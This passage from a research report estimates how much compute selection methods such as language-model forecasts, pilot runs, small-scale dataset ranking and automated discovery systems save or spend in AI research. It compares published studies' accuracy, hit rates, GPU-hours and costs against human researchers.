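The formula that converted agreement into a correlation can also convert pairwise accuracy into a rough predictive validity, r. It assumes that quality and predictions follow bell curves, and that each pair is a random draw from the pool the lab wants to rank. The ranges below are 95% intervals that treat pairs as independent, but many pairs share an idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

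| Judge | Pairs | Correct | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts, majority vote (Wen and colleagues) | 45 published | 48.9% | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.40) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search (Wen and colleagues) | the same 45 | 64.4% | 0.44 (−0.01 to 0.75) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search (Wen and colleagues) | 33 unpublished | 63.6% | 0.41 (−0.11 to 0.77) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with search (Wen and colleagues) | 1,585 published | 77.0% | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
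| GPT-5 (Mule and colleagues) | 869 published | 61.1% | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model (Mule and colleagues) | 869 published | 77.1% | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |

The assumption of random pairs fails for the last two rows, because Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores were roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart, which removed the closest pairs. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs one standard deviation apart and 86% of pairs two apart. After correcting for these distances, both figures correspond to an r of about 0.6, not 0.75. Counting conflicting answers as wrong lowers the model estimates, so even the corrected figures are approximate.

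For specific changes with a clear score, an r of 0.4 to 0.7 is a reasonable estimate for a good current model. That range is above the 0.29 at which a thousand AI ideas overtook ten human ones in the earlier example. If only 50 of the thousand are distinct, the r needed is 0.70, which is at the top of the range.

It is much less certain that experts or models can pick good free-standing projects by reading proposals. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed small experiments based on seven new NLP papers, five at a time. Each model forecast whether its experiments would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked each group of five by how worthwhile they seemed. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI models judged how valuable the results were.

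The proposing models' top choices turned out to be the most valued experiment more often than random picks would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the experiment the model had written down first. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate. However, success was a poor measure of value, because about half of the properly run experiments that missed their threshold still produced informative evidence about the hypothesis.

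A lab choosing among free-standing projects therefore has no well-measured r. If its readers agree as rarely as the safety researchers did, a single reader's r is unlikely to be much above 0.3, which is roughly the break-even point for the thousand AI ideas. Several people scoring independently should do better than one, but the lab would have to check their scores against its own results to learn how much better.

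## How much compute can forecasts and small pilot runs save?

A forecast saves compute only if it leads a lab to skip some experiments. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving an AI agent a fixed budget and a rule or model for deciding which of its own proposals to run. Most of the proposals were specific changes that an evaluator could score. Labs have used small pilot runs for much longer, trying an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one.

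### Fifteen candidates, one run

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, a study led from Meta, added a selection step to a research agent called AIRA-dojo. The agent tackles a machine learning task by writing a program, running it, and then improving whichever program has scored best so far. Normally it writes one new version and runs it. With the selection step, it works like this:

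1. The agent writes 15 new versions of the best program, each independently of the others.
2. A language model compares two versions at a time and picks the more promising one. Its prompt contains their plans and code, along with earlier programs from the same search and their scores.
3. Winners meet winners, as in a knockout tournament, until one version is left.
4. The agent runs that version in full, records its score and starts again.

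Foster and colleagues use what they call a research preference model to choose among candidates. It only ranks them, because language models were unreliable at predicting actual scores in early trials. One variant chooses by reading alone, while another can first run small experiments on the GPU for up to five minutes. The same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and chose among them, so any gain can't come from a stronger judge.

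The test used 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a set of machine learning problems based on published papers. The agent had one H200 GPU for 24 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every search ten times. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst result of any agent on that task and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score after 24 hours | Hours needed to reach 0.684 |
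|---|---|---|
| At random (equivalent to the ordinary agent) | 0.684 | 24.0 |
| By reading | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reading and pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 | not reported |

The last row is an upper limit that no real lab could reach on the same budget, because the budget excluded 14 of every 15 runs the agent made. Reading achieved 42% of the gain in score possible under that limit, and pilot runs achieved 70%.

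The best-of-N formula predicts something similar, since it implies that a screen with predictive validity r captures a share r of a perfect screen's gain. On a separate set of candidate pairs, GPT-5 picked the better candidate 65% of the time by reading and 79% of the time with five-minute pilots, which correspond to an r of about 0.44 and 0.78. The close match is partly luck, because the model and tasks were different and the pairs left out near-ties. Still, it suggests that a lab can use the formula for rough planning.

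The gains were small compared with the variation between searches. On the same task, a search with a preference model would score higher than one without about 59% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals only just exclude 50%, with lower limits of 50.7% for reading and 50.2% for pilots.

A small gain in score can save many hours because progress slows late in a search. The reading variant took 14.9 hours to reach 0.684, and the next nine hours added 0.027. A lab that stops at 0.684 would therefore save more than a third of its 24 hours of GPU time, while one that always uses the full 24 hours would save nothing but get a slightly better program.

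### What the 15 hours leave out

The 24-hour clock covered the full runs and the pilots, but not the time the language model spent reading. Foster and colleagues assume that inference will cost almost nothing in the future. They also measured its current delay as 0.66 hours per search for the reading variant. Counting that delay lowers the final score from 0.711 to 0.708. If the delay built up evenly, the reading variant would have matched the ordinary agent after about 15.3 hours instead of 14.9.

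That correction accounts for waiting time but not for the chips that served the language model. The study also doesn't give a separate cost for writing candidates, though the agent wrote 15 programs for every one it ran and discarded the rest. At the November price of $6.88 an hour for an H200, the nine hours saved were worth about $63 per task. The method saves money only if the extra writing and reading cost less than that.

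A small open model probably meets that condition easily, but a frontier model might not, since in Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison the best model's tokens already cost about twice as much as its chip time. Choosing carefully is more worthwhile when each full run takes thousands of GPU-hours, because writing and reading a proposal costs about the same regardless of the experiment's size.

### What five minutes of testing adds

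Foster and colleagues measured how accuracy improves with longer pilots, using 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier searches on 40 other tasks. In each pair, the correct choice was the candidate that led to the higher score, either directly or through later versions built on it.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 67.4% |
| Three models reading, with Opus 4.8 weighing their arguments | 69.4% |
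| GPT-5 with 5 minutes of pilot runs | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of testing improved GPT-5's choices by 14 percentage points, far more than a panel of three models did. Almost four more hours of testing added less than six points. These results may overstate the value of pilots, which measure early scores. The earlier agent had mostly built on candidates with good early scores, so those candidates had more chances to lead to a high score later.

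A pilot's accuracy also depended on how the agent shortened the run. Pilots on the full dataset predicted the outcome better than pilots on a sample. Agents that dropped the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation chose less accurately, because many solutions depended on those parts. Agents also tended to stop before their time ran out. Foster and colleagues got more informative experiments by telling agents they had 45 minutes when they had five.

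Pilots use the same GPU as full runs, so they slow a search down at first. The pilot variant took 15.5 hours to match the ordinary agent, slightly longer than the reading variant, but it finished with a higher score. On a much shorter budget, reading alone would probably have been better.

A pilot can also mislead if it includes too few test tasks. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026) describes an attempt by the model Qwen3.8-27B to improve itself through further training. The model compared several trained versions on six tasks and chose one that scored 0.75, while the original scored 0.58. On the full set of 37 tasks, the chosen version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. This is consistent with the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

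### Using records of past experiments

The preference model learned only from the current search, but a lab also has results from earlier projects, many of them on different models. As the previous section described, Wang and colleagues at Amazon made a language model's predictions more accurate by showing it records from the same setting, meaning a particular model with its own training recipe and test. They call such a predictor a research world model. Their 2,653 experiments covered nine settings, so they could also test whether records from one setting help predict results in another, and whether better predictions lead to better choices.

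They evaluated predictions in two ways. One was rank correlation, which ranks the candidates by predicted gain and by measured gain, then correlates the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. This measure gives mistakes among the worst candidates as much weight as mistakes among the best, though a lab cares mainly about the best.

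Regret@3 is closer to the decision a lab makes. The predictor chooses 3 candidates from a pool of 16, and its regret is the best gain in the pool minus the best gain among the three. If the best of the 16 improves the score by 0.020 and the best of the three by 0.015, the regret is 0.005. The regret is zero whenever the three include the best candidate.

The next table averages results over five settings in which the experiments changed how a small language model learns from text. Gains are in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Any records a predictor had came only from the other four settings.

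| Predictor | Rank correlation | Regret@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0.0111 |
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.63 | 0.0025 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.73 | 0.0012 |
| Nearest neighbour with records | 0.36 | 0.0046 |

The nearest-neighbour method predicts the median gain of the most similar past experiments. It did worse than Opus 5 did without any records.

Records of earlier experiments in the same setting also reduced regret. In one setting, 320 such records cut Opus 5's regret from 0.0028 to 0.0007. Across five settings, including later training and serving speed, the average reduction was 58%.

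These percentages make the value of records look larger than it is. Without any records, Opus 5 eliminated 77% of the regret of random choice, and records from other settings raised that to 89%. The difference is about 0.0013 bits per byte, while the standard deviation from rerunning an unchanged recipe with new random seeds was 0.003 to 0.006. A lab would not notice the benefit in a single choice, though it could add up over hundreds. In two of the five settings, the improvement in rank correlation was small enough to be due to chance.

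### When a record misleads

The Muon example from the previous section came from Nanochat, a small open training program. The nearest-neighbour method, which didn't account for the recipe already using Muon, predicted that the score would improve by 0.018, but it got worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

Across all the Nanochat experiments, the nearest-neighbour method did worse than random choice, with a regret of 0.0153 compared with 0.0083. Opus 5 had a regret of 0.0022 with the same records. A lab that wants to reuse old results should therefore store the full recipe behind each one and use a predictor that can take the recipe into account.

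Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer project using experiments they had already run. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived and the predictor chose three, learning from each result. The best gain at the end was 15.8% larger with 244 records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6% larger with 244 records from other settings.

Scoring 16 candidates with Opus 5 cost about $6, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment in the study. Choosing three of the 16 and running them would cost about $390, compared with about $2,030 for running them all.

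Producing the records takes the most compute. Experiments in the simulated setting averaged about 18 GPU-hours, so 244 records represent about 4,400 GPU-hours, ten times as much as the 24 experiments they guided. No lab would generate them just to improve its forecasts. But a lab that has already run the experiments can keep the results, including the failures, with almost no extra resources.

### Exploring and refining

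An agent with a limited budget must also decide how long to try new directions before concentrating on the best one. Successive halving follows a schedule set in advance. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts the balance between exploring and concentrating as its budget runs down.

PrimeScientist keeps its research plans in a tree, where each branch develops one direction. For branches it has already tested, it chooses at random with these odds:

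chance of choosing a branch ∝ (average score of the branch)^α, where α = total budget ÷ remaining budget, up to a maximum of 10

Suppose one branch averages 0.8 and another 0.6. At the start, α is 1 and the agent picks the better branch 57% of the time. With half the budget left, α is 2 and the figure rises to 64%. With a tenth left, it reaches 95%. The agent is meant to explore more at the start because early experiments can guide many later ones, while a discovery near the end leaves no time for follow-up.

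Yu and colleagues tested the rule by changing only how the agent chose its branches. In single searches across eight tasks, PrimeScientist's rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always taking the best branch, 0.551 for a standard tree-search rule and 0.546 for random choice.

A repeat with a smaller model on six tasks compared the changing α with fixed values. The changing α averaged 0.537, while fixed values of 0, 3 and 10 averaged 0.502, 0.452 and 0.507. If the balance between exploring and refining explained these differences, the middle value, 3, should not have done worse than both extremes. Each fixed value had only two searches per task, so chance could easily produce gaps this large.

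The study mainly compares PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, an agent that keeps refining a single line of work. On 12 tasks in which the agents had to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 with 13 attempts per task, and AutoResearch scored 0.702 with 27. One task accounts for most of the difference in scores. Without it, PrimeScientist scored 0.753 and AutoResearch 0.727.

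Halving the number of attempts does not necessarily halve the experiment compute. Both agents had the same budget of 1.5 million tokens, but PrimeScientist used some of its tokens for planning, which left fewer for running experiments. Yu and colleagues did not hold GPU time equal between the agents. Their result would matter most to a lab whose attempts each need a lot of compute, but they did not test that case.

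A larger budget does not guarantee a better result either. Meng and colleagues doubled the allowance for services such as training and inference from $500 to $1,000 for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 0.03. The fourth, Claude Opus 5's score on one benchmark, fell by 0.06, even though the agent spent almost twice as much. With one run per case, these changes are weak evidence about the value of extra money.

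For free-standing projects, the nearest equivalent is a study of which ideas to develop further before anyone runs them. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a model write 16 ideas on each of ten topics and then expand a few into detailed plans. The table counts plans that scored at least 6 and did not duplicate another.

| Which ideas the model expanded | Strong, distinct plans | Total tokens |
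|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61,000 |
| Five per topic | 21.8 | 115,000 |
| Four per topic, at random | 22.2 | 105,000 |
| Four per topic, chosen for rank and variety | 23.7 | 105,000 |

Careful selection did only about 7% better than random selection. More importantly, the same small model wrote the ideas and scored them, partly on details that the expansion step was designed to add. Nobody ran any of the plans, so the study gives no evidence that the method saves experiment compute.

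### Do small runs predict large ones?

The pilots in these studies shortened experiments that were already small. A lab preparing to train a large model also has to run its pilots on a smaller model, and hope that the best recipe for the small model is the best for the large one too.

It can go about this in two ways. The simpler is to train every candidate at one small size and pick the winner. The alternative is a scaling ladder, in which the lab trains each candidate at several increasing sizes, using fixed rules to set the learning rate and other details for each size. It then fits a curve through the results and extends the curve to the target size. A common choice is:

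L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

L is the model's loss, or prediction error, and C is the training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, A sets the starting level, and α now sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Another curve converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score.

Researchers can in principle use a ladder to predict a crossover, where the candidate that is worse at small sizes becomes better at large ones. Suppose a new recipe starts with 10% more removable loss than the old one but has an α of 0.06 instead of 0.05. It will overtake the old recipe only after compute has grown about 14,000-fold. Researchers who ran a single pilot would reject the new recipe. With a ladder they could predict that it would eventually win, but only if they measured the 0.01 difference in α accurately enough to trust it.

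*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches at the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained models on 25 text datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. This took about 820,000 H100-hours. Because they had trained models on every dataset at the largest size, they could check whether results from smaller models would have identified the best one.

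Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. Training tokens increased in proportion to model size, so each of these runs needed about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. A lab could test all 25 datasets at the smaller size with a little over half the compute of one large run. This accuracy corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.8, which is higher than models usually achieve by reading proposals.

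None of the eight ladder methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking at a single size. One likely reason is that a ladder splits the budget among several sizes and then estimates a slope from noisy results. The fitted curves often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. The high accuracy of single-size ranking suggests that few real crossovers occurred within this range.

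How well small runs predicted the best datasets depended heavily on the test. On hard benchmarks, small models get almost everything wrong whichever dataset they learned from, so their scores can't separate good datasets from bad ones. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer. With this measure, runs using 0.01% of the target compute ranked datasets correctly more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two coding tests that had been almost unpredictable. On two mathematics tests, the rankings stayed close to chance.

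### Gains that depend on scale

*DataDecide* compared datasets, and results for other kinds of changes may not transfer as well from small runs to large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied changes to the models themselves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured each improvement by how many times less compute a model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes tested, such as newer activation functions, normalisation methods and ways of encoding word order, individually saved less than half the compute. Together they saved about the same proportion at every size, so a small pilot would give a fair estimate of how much such changes save.

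The efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language model, with Transformers, the design behind current ones, grew with compute. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating the trend gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolated figures depend heavily on the fitted slopes.

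Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small experiments can make a transformative idea look modest, and they raise the possibility that some ideas hurt small models but help large ones. In their main example, though, a lab that compared the Transformer with the other design at the smallest size would still have chosen the Transformer, but would have underestimated its value.

Small pilot runs can give bad advice about large ones if they have flaws that disappear at larger scales. This happened with rules for dividing a fixed training budget between a larger model and more data. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured larger models, while a 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla, increased both in equal proportion. The two rules were about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but at the compute levels of 2023 the newer one was an estimated 3.7 times as efficient.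 Later researchers traced the 2020 rule's error partly to details of the small experiments, such as leaving some parameters out of the count and using a warm-up period of fixed length.

Gains from separate pilots also don't multiply when the changes are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested individually, the result was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. A lab that adopts several winning changes at once should test them together before relying on the predicted total.

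The pattern may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they were increasing compute. If so, a lab whose chip supply stopped growing might look for different improvements and find more whose full value shows in a small run.

### How large were the tests?

No study here tested its selection method at anything near the scale of a frontier model:

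| Method | What it selected | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model (Foster and colleagues) | The next program to run | One H200 for 24 hours per task |
| Research world model (Wang and colleagues) | Changes to a training or serving recipe | About 190 million parameters for initial training, 7 billion for later training |
| PrimeScientist (Yu and colleagues) | Research plans | 1.5 million tokens per task, with GPU time not fixed |
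| Budgeted refinement (Zhang) | Ideas to expand | No experiments run |
| Ranking by small runs (Magnusson and colleagues) | Training datasets | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |

*DataDecide* covers jumps in compute as large as the 700-fold one from SmolLM3's pilots to its final run, but they all end at 1 billion parameters. Even SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, took about 330 times as much training compute as the largest *DataDecide* run. To check pilots this way at frontier scale, a lab would have to train the losing candidates at full size too, which would use the compute that pilots are meant to save.

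## What have automated discovery systems got for the compute they spent?

An automated discovery system proposes changes, tests them and builds on the ones that work, while people do little beyond setting the task. Several research groups have published how many candidates their systems tested and how many succeeded, so we can estimate how much testing each success took. Nearly all of these systems look for specific changes that an evaluator can score.

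### A loop of proposals and scores

The systems differ in detail but share a basic loop:

1. A language model reads some earlier programs and their scores, then proposes a change.
2. An evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
3. The system stores the program and its score in a database.
4. The system draws good programs from the database to put in the next prompt.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes FunSearch, an early system from 2023, as the first to show that functions written by a language model could help discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch changed one short function at a time and needed millions of samples from a small model. This was practical because each test took at most 20 minutes on a single CPU.

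Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit hundreds of lines of code in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that a search with so few candidates can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to test each one. A smaller, faster Gemini model writes most of the candidates, and a larger one occasionally contributes better ones.

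AlphaEvolve also evaluates candidates in stages. The user supplies tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate moves to the next test only if it did well enough on the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 candidates face tests of 1, 10 and 100 hours, and a fifth of those tested pass each stage. Testing then takes 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 7,000 hours, compared with 100,000 hours if every candidate went straight to the longest test. As with successive halving, an early test may eliminate a candidate that would have done well later.

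Novikov and colleagues found that their search did worse on both problems used for this comparison when the models started from the same program every time instead of building on earlier results. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, but this search did worse when it used only a small one, so better proposals can partly replace additional tests.

### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

Google put some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries into use in its own data centres and model training. The table shows three of the main results.

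| What AlphaEvolve changed | How the evaluator scored it | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines | A simulator using past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing resources |
| The rule for dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Running time on Google's own chips | 23% faster multiplication, 1% less training time |
| Code for the attention step of a widely used model | Running time, with checks that the output stayed correct | 32% faster |

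In the second row, a large gain on a test had a small effect overall because the multiplication code accounts for only part of Gemini's training time. The gain still recurs in every run that uses the code. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had previously taken engineers months.

Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that AlphaEvolve had also reduced the extra data written by Google's Spanner database by 20%, and that its work on compilers had led to software taking up nearly 9% less storage. Google began selling general access in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of a large training pipeline after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates, and that the retailer Coolblue reduced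 the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in about 200 iterations. The seller chose to publish these successes, so they don't show how often a search finds nothing.

Google's reports also give the savings but not the compute spent finding them. If a hypothetical search tested 1,000 candidates at 100 chip-hours each, it would use 100,000 chip-hours. A change that cut training time by 1% would save that much after 10 million chip-hours of training. A company that trains very large models could reach that point quickly, but a university group might never reach it.

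### Searching for better training methods

AlphaEvolve's results at Google mostly made existing computations faster without changing what they computed. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tried the harder task of changing how a model learns. For that paper, a team led by Chenglei Si and Zitong Yang built an automatic executor that turns a written idea into an experiment. A model writes ten versions of the code change in parallel and revises each one up to twice if it doesn't fit the existing program. The executor takes the first version that fits, waits for free GPUs and runs it.

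The researchers gave the system two tasks. For pretraining, it had to improve a 124-million-parameter language model that trained for 25 minutes. For post-training, it had to improve a method for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics. Each search lasted ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for pretraining and 50 for post-training. In the early rounds, about half of the new ideas combined earlier successes, and the other half had to be unlike anything already tried. The share of combinations then grew in later rounds.

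| | Starting code | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: minutes to reach the target loss | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The two human results took very different amounts of effort. The pretraining figure is the nanoGPT speedrun record as of December 2025, which many contributors had worked on for more than a year. The post-training figure is the best result from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The AI system's lead of 0.6 points over the best student is small, and the winner's curse could explain it, because the system's score is the highest from hundreds of attempts.

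For pretraining, 800 ideas at 25 minutes on eight GPUs would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, or $7,900 at the November price of an H100. That is an upper estimate, since some ideas failed to run. With GPT-5, three rounds of search with feedback found a clearly better result than the best of 240 ideas that the model wrote without seeing any results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving throughout the search, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early.

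The models proposed both adjustments to existing settings and new algorithms, and the new algorithms were riskier. On the pretraining task, GPT-5's adjustments had an average loss of 3.254, almost the same as the starting code's 3.255, while its new algorithms averaged a much worse 3.894. But GPT-5's best result, 3.170, came from a new algorithm, and its best adjustment reached only 3.195. A lab that compared the two kinds of proposal by average loss would have missed this result by dropping new algorithms, although they also had more chances to produce it because GPT-5 proposed more than five times as many of them as adjustments.

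The researchers did not test whether the improvements carried over to larger models or other datasets.

### Why training raised the average idea but not the best

The same study also used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the ideas, Qwen3-30B. The model generated many research ideas, each idea's experimental result served as its reward, and training strengthened whatever behaviour led to high rewards. An idea that failed to run received zero.

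Average scores rose on both tasks. On mathematics, the average rose from 25.3% to 34.3% after 40 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend on either task.

Scoring failures as zero encouraged the model to propose safer ideas. Ideas it had reasoned about at length were less likely to run, probably because they were more complicated, and its reasoning became much shorter during training. In the first pretraining round, 51 of the 128 ideas either replaced one normalisation method with another or averaged the model's parameters over time. By the last round, 119 of the 128 made one of these two simple changes.

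In the best-of-N formula, training raised the mean but sharply reduced the effective number of ideas. Much of the increase in the mean may have come from fewer failed runs. Even at the end of training, the average mathematics idea scored well below the unmodified starting code's 48.0%.

Sixty-eight rounds of 128 pretraining ideas would take up to about 29,000 GPU-hours, roughly eleven times as much as one evolutionary search. The search also used stronger models, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The researchers also tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but stopped those trials early when they saw no clear gain.

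### DeepScientist's 21 successes

Few groups publish complete figures for how many ideas their system rejected, tested and kept. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports them for a system that tried to beat published methods on three tasks: finding which agent caused a team of AI agents to fail, speeding up a language model's output, and detecting AI-written text. The system ran for about a month on 16 H800 GPUs.

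DeepScientist generated ideas, and a language model scored each one for usefulness, quality and how informative a test of it might be. The system combined these scores to choose which ideas to run. A coding agent then implemented each chosen idea on top of the best existing method. If the result beat that method, other agents ran further experiments and wrote a paper.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
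|---|---|---|
| Ideas written | about 5,000 | |
| Ideas tested | about 1,100 | 22% |
| Successes | 21 | 1.9% |

The tests used just over 20,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 18 per test and 950 per success. At the November hourly price of an H100, each success would cost around $2,800 in GPU time.

Some of the 21 successes were small steps. Together they led to five papers, at about 4,000 GPU-hours per paper, and three of the five were on successive methods for detecting AI text. The gains over the best human methods varied widely. Accuracy at identifying the failing agent rose from 16.7% to 47.5% in one setting, while the language model's output became only 1.9% faster. Three human reviewers gave the papers an average score of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for ICLR 2025 submissions. Human experts had supervised the system and filtered out false results.

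The screen seems to have helped, but it cannot have helped as much as the measured success rates suggest. Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task and found a success rate of "effectively zero", compared with 1–3% for the ideas the system chose. But the screen kept 22% of the ideas, so even if it had kept every successful one, it would have raised the success rate only by a factor of about 4.5. The 21 known successful ideas alone make up 0.42% of the pool. At that rate, 300 random tests would produce 1.3 successes on average, and none 28% of the time.

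Experts examined 300 of the failures and found that implementation errors had stopped about 60% of them early. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 ideas were properly tested, and 4.6% of those succeeded. Better coding agents could therefore more than double the number of successes from the same ideas, provided that the ideas lost to errors were as good as the rest. Agents may already be improving in this way. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, two Claude models completed more than 90% of their pretraining experiments.

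Adding GPUs also seemed to help. In a separate one-week trial where parallel searches shared their results, DeepScientist found one success with 4 GPUs and eleven with 16. Weng and colleagues call the relationship nearly linear, but these counts are too small to confirm that.

### Hundreds of tests in a weekend

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a small training program, trains for about five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. According to Fortune (2026), the agent completed 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of 2.9%. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%, which is some evidence that the gains were not specific to the model used for testing.

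A shorter run can cost very little. VentureBeat reports that one overnight run completed 126 experiments. According to an agent's own report, posted on behalf of Karpathy, the result improved from 0.998 to 0.970 bits per byte. At five minutes each on one GPU, the experiments would have taken 10.5 GPU-hours, or about $31 of H100 time.

DeepScientist and autoresearch had similar hit rates, but their definitions of success differed, and autoresearch counted small improvements to a simple program. The compute per success is the compute per test divided by the hit rate. At a hit rate of 1.9%, projects as large as the 61,000-hour study of training data for AI agents would use 3.2 million H100-hours per success, at a cost of about $9.4 million.

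### People and agents on the same budget

An agent with a low hit rate could still be a better use of money than a person. The earliest careful comparison is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven research engineering tasks. Both groups had one to six H100s and could check their scores as they worked.

| Total time per task | Result |
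|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the people |
| 8 hours | People were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | People scored twice as high as the best agent |

Most agent attempts barely improved on the starting code, but agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, and an occasional solution was excellent. This helps agents when the time budget is short, because a person may still be reading the code. People gained more from extra time. The models were o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now far behind the best, so the exact time budgets at which people overtook agents are mainly of historical interest.

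These tasks were new to everyone. METR (2026), the research organisation behind RE-Bench, later argued that the nanoGPT speedrun would also be a useful test, because its long public history shows roughly how much human effort each improvement took. In July, METR used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

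To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and reduced training time by a total of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records from their code and discussions, then raised those estimates because the model had underestimated the two contributors' hours. Combining the two methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. METR valued this time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost to $2,500 for each 1%.

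METR then started six models from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use up to 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days. Because training times vary from run to run, METR repeated each claimed improvement more than 40 times. In these repeats, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The next table shows the best two, with their horizons under three assumptions about what a 1% improvement costs people.

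| Model | Confirmed gain | At $1,000 per 1% | At $2,500 per 1% | At $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human work would buy an improvement of about 4%, well above what either agent achieved. But METR may have underestimated the cost of human work. It left out roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours the contributors spent on an average record. If human improvements cost twice as much as METR assumed, the agents would remain competitive at larger budgets.

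The comparison looks worse for agents if chips are scarce. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, while each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all of his records. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." If a lab values a GPU-hour at twice its rental price, a $10,000 agent run that spent $8,000 on chips would count as $18,000, while the cost of the human work would hardly change. METR thinks its agents used their chips inefficiently, so a better setup could reduce this difference, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have produced much larger gains, because the agents' progress slowed early.

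People's ideas often fail too. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the one that worked reduced training time by 3.1%. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variations, many of them small adjustments to the same few settings, and gained about 1% in total.

The two best agents made ten main changes between them. The speedrun's maintainer judged seven good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only 50–60% of the agents' gains. One of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading training data, impressed him. He described most of the others as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

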